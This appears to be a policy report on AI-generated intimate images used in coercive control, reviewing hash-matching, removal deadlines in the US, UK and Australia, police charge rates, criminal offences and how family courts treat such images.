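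Even a victim who has a copy of one fake cannot hash the next one in advance. *Understanding CSAM detection*, an explainer from the industry group Tech Coalition, describes the same limit for child sexual abuse material, where hash-matching finds only content that someone has already identified. StopNCII accepts up to 20 hashes at a time, and adding more later requires a new case. At the average price Gibson and colleagues found, 20 more fakes would cost an abusive partner about six dollars.

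A platform could catch new fakes by searching every sexual image that users upload for the victim's face. It would have to store her face data and scan the faces of many people who never asked for it. An abusive partner could also register her face himself, perhaps to find accounts she had hidden from him. Any such service would need a stronger identity check than a live selfie, which he can force her to take.

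Platforms can limit the spread of pictures the victim has never seen, but only after the first upload. The *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to companies, suggests that they fingerprint the pictures they remove and share the fingerprints (hashes) with StopNCII. That would stop exact or nearly exact copies from spreading to other participating platforms, even if the victim never had the file.

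StopNCII works fairly well for a victim whose partner controls her phone, because it doesn't collect her name and giving an email address is optional. But anyone with her case number and PIN can withdraw the whole case, so she should keep them where he cannot look. She should also leave out the email address if he reads her messages.

StopNCII's tool is less useful when the harm depends on a family's standards. It accepts only nude or sexual images, including images of people in underwear, and StopNCII says it cannot take culturally sensitive images outside these categories. For example, it would not accept a fake of a woman in modest clothes embracing another man, even if her relatives would cut her off over it.

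### The 48-hour duty in the United States

A victim who finds a picture online can use the removal process in U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which platforms have had to offer since 19 May 2026. A valid request is a written one with four parts:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information
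- contact details for her or her representative

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove "any known identical copies". What counts as reasonable is unclear, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. It is also uncertain whether a resized copy counts as identical. A platform that uses perceptual hashing would find such a copy easily and has little reason to keep it.

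Being able to use a representative matters a great deal to a woman whose husband reads her email, because a support worker can sign the request and receive every reply. A platform that insists on writing to the victim herself would remove this protection and could reveal her complaint to him.

The Act's definition of consent is helpful too, because it excludes permission given under force, duress or coercion. Agreeing to have a picture created also doesn't count as agreeing to have it published. So if a man answers a complaint with a record of his wife's live selfie, the platform should not treat that record as settling the matter.

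The Act covers social media, messaging, gaming and sites for sharing images and videos. The law firm Wiley explains in *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* that it does not cover broadband or email providers. The FTC wants platforms to accept requests from people without an account, which helps a victim who has left social media and then learns of a false profile in her name. It also recommends giving each request a tracking number.

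The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a picture that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The FTC applies the removal duty to such forgeries, but an abuser might argue that the definition excludes a crude fake, or one with "AI" printed across it. A platform would be unwise to accept that argument, because an obvious fake can still humiliate the victim. The Act protects platforms that remove a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

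The FTC began by reminding 15 large companies, including the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, of their duties. *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) explains that the agency opened a complaints site on the day enforcement started and can seek $53,088 per violation. The next day, it warned a dozen companies that offer nudify tools and appeared to have no process for removing pictures from their own sites (FTC, 2026). These warnings reach further into the app layer than Daffalla and colleagues expected, but they help only victims whose pictures the sites display.

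The FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under the removal duty so far. Before enforcement began, CyberScoop reported that experts had questions about the agency's resources and priorities. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to complain to the agency if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but the victim still needs the picture removed that day.

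Forty-eight hours is also long enough for most of the damage to happen. Suppose half the people who will ever see a post see it in the first 12 hours, half of the rest in the next 12, and so on. By the deadline, 94% of them will have seen it, even if the victim reports the post the moment it appears. Removal helps more with pictures that would otherwise stay online for years, where a future employer might find them.

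### Britain and Australia

British rules put more weight on blocking pictures before people see them. In its *Statement* (2026), published in May, Ofcom decided to recommend hash-matching with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies the measure to large services at medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and to high-risk services that host pornography, offer file-sharing or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Providers should check existing pictures as well as new uploads. When they learn of an abusive picture missing from a database they use, they should try to have its hash added.

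Ofcom (2026) gave companies until 30 September to have the technology in place or prove they had something equally effective. It opened an enforcement programme on 9 September, and its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) still listed the programme as open in late October.

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a duty to remove reported pictures within 48 hours. According to a UK government policy paper, the duty applies to search services as well as platforms, and covers any content that is "the same, or substantially the same" as the reported picture. That wording should cover resized and lightly edited copies, which the American phrase may miss, but probably not a new fake of the same woman in another scene. The law firm Osborne Clarke says people can also be personally criminally liable if they fail to comply with an Ofcom decision on intimate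 images. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the new duty.

Australia relies more on its regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, a victim can complain to the Commissioner, who can order a platform, a web host or the person who posted the image to remove it, normally within 24 hours. The law covers altered images and threats to post them, so a victim can complain before any image is posted. This suits coercive control better than a system that applies only after publication.

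None of the three regulators seems to have published the share of valid reports that platforms resolve on time, which would best show whether these deadlines work. Tracking numbers would let the FTC calculate that share.

The available evidence about reporting predates both 48-hour duties and concerns how victims experience the process. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who had reported intimate images to platforms. They wanted the images removed and the perpetrators stopped, but found the process hostile and opaque. The study argues that such treatment adds to the original trauma because victims have to depend on the institution that is failing them. Thirteen interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they give regulators reason to check more than speed, since a platform could send a victim several automated refusals and still meet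 its deadline.

### Where the pictures go

Removal duties suit public posts, but many abusers in the documented cases sent pictures privately to people the victim knew.

| Route | Documented case | Can hash-matching block it? | Can a report remove it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace and family chat groups | Jesse used WhatsApp groups, one of which included his former lover's daughter | No, because WhatsApp encrypts messages | Not from members' phones | No effect |
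| Texts to relatives | Strahler messaged his victims' mothers | No | Not from the recipients' phones | No effect |
| Direct messages on social media | Extortionists sent a fake of Lincoln to a Facebook friend | Only if the company can read messages and checks them | Sometimes | Slows at best |
| Dating apps | Eugene posted fakes of his former boyfriend | Yes, if the app takes part and the picture is on the list | Yes, once the victim knows | Slows or repairs |
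| An account in the victim's name | Taylor learned of one from messages at work | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, though the false account may remain | Slows or repairs |
| Pornography sites | Sarah found out from an emailed warning | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if the site obeys | Slows or repairs |

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a picture and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it, so the messaging company cannot fingerprint it. StopNCII therefore works only on public-facing services. Ofcom's hash-matching measure likewise applies only to content "communicated publicly". The FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms, but a company can hardly search for copies in messages it cannot read.

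An app could compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images on the sender's phone before encrypting the message. This would check everyone's private messages to catch a few, and it would weaken the privacy that victims also need when they write to a friend or a lawyer. It would still miss any new fake. For coercive control, the loss of privacy seems too great for the protection gained.

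People in the chat can do more than the messaging company. A group administrator can often delete a picture for everyone and remove the sender, and an employer that runs its own chat system can do the same. This only works if someone acts quickly and takes the victim's side. An employer can decide in advance who will do this, which costs nothing and doesn't require the victim to report the picture herself.

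Private routes also change the earlier example of the teacher whose husband threatens to send a fake nude to the head of her school. Fast removal lowered the harm she expected from 80 to 45, enough for her to refuse his demand, but it works only if he posts the picture where a platform can remove it. If he emails it to the head, the harm stays at 80 and she gives in. Platform safeguards therefore protect her better against exposure to strangers than against exposure to the few people whose opinion she fears most.

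If a search engine delists a page, people who look up the victim's name no longer find it there, though anyone with the address can still open it. Google plans to use StopNCII's hashes to keep matching pictures out of its results, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. This would help when a foreign website ignores removal requests, but not when the victim has no copy of the picture, unless someone else adds its hash.

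### Tools for survivors

*Digital violence, real world harm* (2025) is a broader review of ways to prevent intimate image abuse and support victims around the world. Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it, and the UK government published it. An article about the project in SecurityBrief UK stresses that the safeguards in commercial models do not apply to open-weight ones. Survivors therefore need tools that work without help from the company whose model made the picture, such as StopNCII, which needs only the finished image.

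The same article mentions a global survey in which 7% of people were survivors of intimate image abuse and a further 39% knew one. Many of the people who know a survivor would presumably help if they could. StopNCII does not let them submit hashes, while American law lets an authorised person request a removal. Letting an authorised support worker submit hashes would close part of this gap and help a woman who cannot safely keep the picture on her own phone.

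### False reports and lawful pictures

Critics of fast removal fear that platforms will delete lawful material rather than risk a penalty. Under the American law, if the FTC penalised every failure, a platform that thought a report had only a 1% chance of being valid would still face an expected penalty of $531 for ignoring it. Removing the picture in good faith carries no legal risk. The FTC will not catch every failure, so the real figure is lower, but platforms still have an incentive to delete. Adult performers, artists and people who post lawful nude pictures of themselves would be harmed most. The Act's removal section gives people no formal way to contest the removal of a picture they posted.

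An abusive partner could exploit weak identity checks. Suppose a woman earns her living from lawful sexual pictures of herself, and her former husband repeatedly reports them as non-consensual. He knows her signature and perhaps her email password, so he can pose as her or claim that she has authorised him. Each removal costs her money and reminds her that he can still interfere with her work. He could also enter her pictures into StopNCII, which asks for no proof of identity. Under the five questions, both safeguards need a warning that he can use them against her.

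Supporters of fast removal can reply that leaving a fake up does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the picture the next day but cannot make people forget the fake. This argument is persuasive for most users, but less so for someone who loses a week's income to a mistaken removal or is trying to leave a husband who controls her money.

Human review answers more of the objection. SWGfL says partner platforms send matches to moderation before acting on them. Ofcom's draft measure treats a hash as unverified if nobody has confirmed that the original picture was abusive, as with the hashes victims make at home. The first time a picture matches such a hash, it says, the provider should review the picture. Providers should also try to remove wrong hashes from the databases they use, review their error rates at least every six months and let users appeal.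 These steps would catch a husband who hashes his wife's holiday photographs. They would work less well on a nude picture, because a reviewer cannot tell by looking whether she chose to post it.

An appeals process copied from the counter-notice procedure in American copyright law would put victims at risk. That procedure lets the person who posted something dispute its removal, and the complainant may then have to go to court to keep it offline. An abuser could use it to force the victim into a legal fight and perhaps to learn her new address. A safer appeal would go only to the platform, which would ask each side for information separately and share no identifying details between them.

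Platforms should also look at who is reporting whom. If someone files twenty reports about one woman's account and she contests them all from a device she has used for years, the pattern suggests harassment. The platform should contact her through a channel she chooses, since an abusive partner may control her usual email address.

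## Police, courts and support when a threat has been made

When a man threatens his wife in person, platforms have nothing to remove. She is more likely to tell a friend, a domestic abuse service or the police. Any of them can make her safer, but they can also put her in more danger by acting too quickly. In the earlier example, a teacher's estranged husband says he will send a fake nude to the head of her school unless she drops her request about the children's weekends. She might tell a colleague.

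### What the colleague can do, and when

The colleague should first find out how dangerous the husband is, because every later step may anger him. This means asking whether he has ever choked his wife or threatened to kill her, whether the violence is getting worse, and what he did the last time she defied him. A worrying answer is a reason to call a specialist domestic abuse service before doing anything about the picture or the accounts, and immediate danger is a reason to call the police. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, has had a team for abuse through technology since 2017. Jones writes in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Refuge's study of police records, that the risk to a woman is often higher after she has left.

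The danger may also come from relatives. For *‘Devastating, like it broke me’* (2022), Henry, Gavey and colleagues interviewed 25 victims of image-based sexual abuse in New Zealand in 2017 and 2018. One of them, Tia, told only a close friend, because a picture of her without a hijab put her at risk of "honour-based" violence.

Removing a picture can provoke an abusive husband to retaliate, just as suddenly locking him out of an account can. It shows him that his wife has asked for help, which he may take as a sign that she is leaving for good. It also weakens his control over her, and he may try to regain it by publishing the picture elsewhere, making a worse fake or hurting her. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

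Saving evidence is safer, provided he can't see her doing it. If her phone copies photos to a family account, a screenshot of his threat may appear on his tablet. The colleague can instead use another phone to photograph her screen, including the sender's name or number and the date, and she should keep the original messages. If he made the threat aloud, or showed her the fake only on his own phone, she can make a note the same day of what he said and what the picture showed. If he sent her the fake, she can also fingerprint it with StopNCII now, since he won't notice unless a platform later blocks his upload.

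Whether to request removal depends on where the picture is and where she lives. If it is on a public site and she lives apart from him, the colleague should record the page and its address and then help her report it, because more people will see the picture the longer it stays up. A woman who still lives with the man may be safer leaving it up until she has somewhere to go, even though that is painful.

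Confronting an abusive partner at this stage is rarely worth the risk, because he would learn what she has saved and could wipe his phone. An outside authority can sometimes confront him more effectively. Gina, another of the New Zealand interviewees, wanted an organisation that "could scare him a little bit". Netsafe, the country's online safety agency, planned to speak to the man first, and she said it resolved the matter quickly. Outside intervention can also fail, as it did when Strahler carried on after a police warning.

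The teacher should start with a device her husband has never touched. She can open a new email account on the colleague's computer and use it to write to the service, the police and the school, while her old accounts still look normal. Once he can no longer easily reach her, she can change all her passwords in one sitting, starting with her email, because that is where her other accounts send reset links. She should then turn off location sharing and check the children's tablets.

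A woman can leave the police report until last only if it is safe to wait, and she may not want to make one at all. Only six of the 25 New Zealand interviewees had any contact with the police about the images, and three of the six found the police helpful. Rachel was glad that the man faced charges. Harriet went to the police only to get her pictures off Facebook, and Kerry feared becoming known as the girl who took him to court. A helper who insists on a report takes away another decision from a woman whose partner already controls too many of them.

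### Making, sharing and threatening

If she does report, police in England and Wales can now consider several offences. Since 6 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Prosecutors don't have to prove a motive, and a request is a crime even if nobody makes the picture. The defendant can argue that he reasonably believed she consented, or that he had a reasonable excuse.

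Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers sharing intimate images and threatening to share them. Like making a fake, the basic sharing offence requires no motive and currently carries at most six months in prison. If the prosecution proves that the defendant shared the picture to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, the maximum rises to two years.

Threatening to share an intimate image also carries up to two years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the man intended someone to fear he would carry out the threat, or was reckless about whether they would fear it. It does not have to prove that the picture exists, so the offence covers a man who only pretends to have a fake, whom no safeguard in a model, app or platform can stop. Because recklessness is enough, it is harder for him to defend himself by saying he was joking. The person he frightens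 can be anyone who knows the woman in the picture, so the offence would cover threats like those Strahler made to his victims' mothers.

Prosecutors must start a case for making or requesting a fake within three years of the offence and within six months of having enough evidence. If a woman finds a fake on an old laptop four years after her husband made it, prosecutors can no longer charge him with making it.

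The time limit for prosecuting basic sharing is six months, the ordinary limit for minor offences. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would extend it to match the limit for making a fake, but that change was not in force in July 2026. Until it is, if a woman discovers a post seven months after it was shared, prosecutors must prove one of the motives required for the more serious offences, which have no such limit. The threat offence also has no such limit.

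Other countries' laws on sexual deepfakes differ most on threats. Bailie (2026) compared these laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*. The table combines that comparison with the wording of section 66B and the US Take It Down Act.

| Place | What a man must threaten to do | What prosecutors must prove about his intentions | Does it cover a threat with no image behind it? |
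|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Share an intimate image | He meant to cause fear or was reckless about it | Yes, expressly |
| US, federal law | Publish an intimate image or fake | A purpose such as intimidation, coercion or extortion | Arguably, but the Act has no express rule |
| Texas | Make or distribute a sexual deepfake | Intent to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate | Very probably, since he can threaten to make one |
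| New South Wales | Alter someone's image to make it intimate | Depends on the state's wording | Very probably, for the same reason |
| South Australia | Distribute an AI-made sexual depiction | He meant to cause fear or was recklessly indifferent | Unclear |

American prosecutors need to prove the purpose behind a threat. In cases of coercive control they usually can, because a demand that the victim stay in the relationship is evidence of coercion. Purpose is harder to prove when an abusive partner sends a threat without a demand.

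Australia's federal offence covers transmitting a sexual deepfake, with up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made or altered it. Victoria punishes production, distribution and threats with up to three years. South Korea has some of the heaviest penalties, with up to seven years for making a sexual deepfake and three for possessing, buying, saving or watching one. Those Korean offences all require an image, so prosecutors would have to use another law on threats if the abuser was bluffing and no image existed.

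The law in England is clear, but some officers get it wrong. Jones reports that police told some women they could not act until the pictures had been shared, although Parliament made it a crime in 2021 to threaten to share such pictures. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes the offence as covering both threats and images that only appear to show someone. A helper can take the section number of the offence to the police station.

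### How many reports lead to a charge

Refuge sent freedom-of-information requests to all 43 police forces in England and Wales, asking about intimate image offences recorded between July 2021 and February 2026. Twenty-seven replied in time, and the 25 that gave outcomes had recorded 21,905 offences.

| Outcome | Offences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Police charged or summonsed someone | 1,047 | 4.8% |
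| Police identified a suspect, but the victim did not support action or withdrew | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Police identified a suspect and the victim supported action, but the evidence fell short | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Everything else, including cases with no identified suspect | 8,593 | 39.2% |

Recorded offences rose from 4,058 in the first full year to 5,151 in the year to June 2025, but charges barely changed, from 236 to 233, so the charge rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%. Among forces, it ranged from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys, which recorded only 112 offences, to 10.4% in Cheshire. Devon and Cornwall, with 1,384 offences, charged 3.0%, and the difference from Cheshire is too large to be chance. If all 25 forces had matched Cheshire's rate, they would have charged about 2,270 people, more than twice as many as they did. Some of the gap may come from how forces record offences, but it suggests that the law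 is not the only thing holding charges down.

The figures exclude London's Metropolitan Police and 17 other forces, and some of the most recent cases may still lead to charges. The figures also don't separate synthetic images from real ones, or partners from strangers, so nobody can use them to calculate how often police charge a partner who makes a synthetic image.

There is even less evidence on threats. Eleven police forces could count them separately, and threats made up 2,347 (21.4%) of their 10,960 offences. Recorded threats rose by 344% in three years, but forces did not have to record them separately until 31 January 2024, so better record-keeping probably explains much of the increase. In the eight forces that gave outcomes for the year to June 2025, 5.1% of threats led to a charge. Refuge's totals imply at most about 40 such charges, too few to show that threats are more likely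 to lead to a charge than other image offences. Refuge's technology team has not supported any woman whose abuser was convicted of threatening to share an image.

A formal complaint to the police watchdogs reports similar findings. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*, which the campaign group submitted in October 2026 with the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day, gives a charge rate of 4.5% across 39 forces in 2025. That figure comes from much the same police records, so it is not independent confirmation. In the complaint's survey of survivors, 65% of those who had gone to the police described problems with gathering evidence, and 48% said they would not report such abuse again. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to answer a campaign group's survey, so the true shares may be lower.

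Police records show that a victim withdrew, but not why. Refuge's staff hear that some officers blame women for having shared pictures, that some women don't want a series of officers looking at the images, and that some are afraid the man will retaliate. That fear seems especially likely when he has threatened her, because he has often told her not to go to the police.

### Finding out who made a fake

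Police may have less evidence to work with when a sexual image is synthetic. In *Traces of Abuse*, Wyss and colleagues wrote four scenarios and compared how each would unfold before and after generative AI: a former partner sharing sexual images, sextortion, secret sexual photography and the sending of unwanted sexual pictures. They based the scenarios on earlier studies and reported cases but did not examine police files, so they can identify which clues might disappear but not how often investigations fail as a result.

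Investigators use digital traces first to find suspects and then to test whether a particular suspect did it. AI makes finding a suspect harder because a fake need not show the man or his home, and because an extortionist who doesn't have to coax a real photograph out of his victim has fewer conversations in which he might reveal who he is. The police can ask a platform for the uploader's email and IP addresses, but they cannot ask a nudify service for its records until they know which service he used, and they usually need his phone to find that out.

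Once police have a suspect's phone, they may find more evidence if he made the image with AI than if he took it with a camera. They look for nudify software, the original photograph, the finished fake and a login to the account that posted it. The AI service may also hold his uploads, payments and internet address. Each trace counts against him only to the extent that it is more likely to be there if he made the image than if he did not. For example, using invented figures, if police would find nudify software on the phones of 60% of men who had made a fake and 2% of men who had not, finding it would multiply the odds of his guilt by 30. If the original was a holiday photograph of his wife, it would be strong evidence on a stranger's phone but almost no evidence on his, because a husband would have it anyway.

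Even good digital evidence leaves gaps. Finding the software on a family tablet doesn't show who used it, and a phone with no such files on it may only mean that the partner deleted them.

When a partner makes the threat openly, the woman knows who he is, so identifying the suspect is less of a problem. In Refuge's data, police had identified a suspect in at least 61% of cases, and most of those still ended without a charge. It is harder for police to get to his devices before he clears them. Refuge's team describes officers who invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, giving him time to destroy evidence, and others who took the woman's phone instead of his. Some returned a man's device with the pictures still on it and told him not to share them again. Strahler also still had files after his first arrest.

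Before anyone contacts the husband, the colleague can therefore ask the officer how the police will secure his phone and where he will be that night. #NotYourPorn wants police to use protective orders and bail conditions wherever victims need them. Either can forbid him from contacting her, which matters most in the hours after he learns of the report.

### Charging the pattern or the picture

If the husband also reads her messages and controls her money, prosecutors can charge coercive control under section 76, the image offences, or both. Welsh (2023), in *Responding to ‘image-based domestic abuse’*, argues for section 76, which connects the threat with the other abuse that makes it effective and lets the woman describe all of it. The maximum sentence is also longer, at five years compared with two for threatening to share an image. Image cases usually involve domestic abuse. In the year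 to March 2019, prosecutors flagged 83% of the 376 prosecutions under the old sharing offence as related to domestic abuse.

Part of Welsh's case against the image offences no longer applies. The old sharing offence required an intention to cause distress, whereas a controlling man mainly wants obedience. The offence also excluded images altered to look sexual. Section 66B replaced it and dropped the need to prove intent for basic sharing, according to the barristers' chambers 5KBW.

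The best argument for charging each image offence is that one message can be enough. Section 76 requires repeated or continuous behaviour and a serious effect on the victim, but a man may get all the obedience he wants from a single threat. A woman who has slowly adapted to his rules may also struggle to describe how they changed her daily life, while the threat offence doesn't require her to show any effect. In research that Welsh cites, officers believed they needed an enormous amount of material to prove coercive control, and they avoided the charge when a simpler one was available.

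Welsh worries that a better image offence will make this worse by giving officers an easy charge and a reason to stop investigating. That is a real risk, but if police waited to prove the whole pattern, some abusers would never be charged. Police should charge the threat as soon as they can prove it, then ask the woman whether her partner controls her money, movements and friendships before they close the case. Each further charge may require her to give more evidence, so she should have a say in how far they go.

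Charging the pattern of abuse also covers pictures that the image offences leave out, such as a fake of a fully clothed woman kissing a man her family has never met. The government is now considering that gap. On 2 December 2026 it opened an eight-week call for evidence on real, altered, synthetic and avatar-based images, intimate or not, used to humiliate, threaten or coerce women and girls (Ministry of Justice, *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse*, 2026). Ministers want to know how common such abuse is, what harm it does, how technology contributes and whether the law should go further. They are asking victims' organisations, criminal justice staff, researchers, technology specialists and people with relevant experience. Domestic abuse services could respond with evidence of how often abusive partners use harmful pictures that are not sexual.

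### When the picture reaches the family court

Separated parents who never go to criminal court may still face each other in family court over their children. *Endless litigation in family court as a method of post-separation coercive control* (2025) uses evidence from Britain, Ireland, Australia and the United States to show how abusive fathers can use repeated court cases to keep control, and how courts can mistake a mother's protective steps for hostility.

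According to the University of Exeter, Charlotte Bishop found that family courts tend to treat sexual abuse and coercive control as competing types of abuse and intimate images as neutral evidence. A judge might then consider what a photograph proves about one night without asking why the father kept it for six years. He may not need to produce it, because Bishop says the existence of such pictures can deter a woman from leaving, or from telling the court about abuse, if she fears they would damage her credibility.

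The leading English judgment is Re M (2022), in which Mrs Justice Knowles set out how judges should handle intimate images in disputes over children. Bishop (2025), in *The Gendered Risks of Admitting Intimate Images as Evidence*, accepts that the judgment limits indiscriminate use of these images but objects that it still admits them where necessary and proportionate. A man might submit a picture of his former wife smiling in bed to show that the relationship was loving, when she had smiled because she was afraid. Restricting who sees the picture doesn't solve this, because he has still made her answer for it in front of a judge. Bishop also wants courts to ask whether he obtained the image through threats or surveillance and whether it is part of a pattern. Her argument rests on legal analysis, so it doesn't show how many cases this danger affects.

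When a picture may be fake, the court has to consider whether it is real before all of these, and there seems to be no settled procedure for doing so. Suppose the teacher's husband gives the court a nude picture as proof that she has been sending such images to other men. The judge should first ask whether the picture matters to the children's welfare, because a sexual picture of a parent seldom does. If the judge excludes it on that ground, the teacher doesn't have to prove that it is fake. But her husband may already have made the court suspect her, and she may want a finding that the picture is false.

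If the picture does matter, he should have to show that it is genuine, since he is the one relying on it. If she had to pay an expert to disprove every picture, he could exhaust her savings while spending very little on fakes. The court could order him to produce the original file, explain when and how he got it, and hand over the device for examination. If he has only a copy and cannot say where it came from, the judge has good reason to give it little weight. A missing watermark should not count as evidence that the picture is genuine.

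If the court found that he made the picture, it would become evidence against him, both of a crime and of how he behaves towards the children's mother. Submitting it to the court might be a separate offence. Under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, a person shares an image by giving or showing it to someone else by any means, which, read literally, includes giving it to a court. He would presumably argue that he had a reasonable excuse, but the court should find that hard to accept if he knew the picture was fake.

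Conversely, if she presents the fake he sent her, or a screenshot of his threat, he can say that she made it herself with AI. The original messages on her phone, the colleague's dated photograph of the screen and a note written the same day would all help her rebut that claim.
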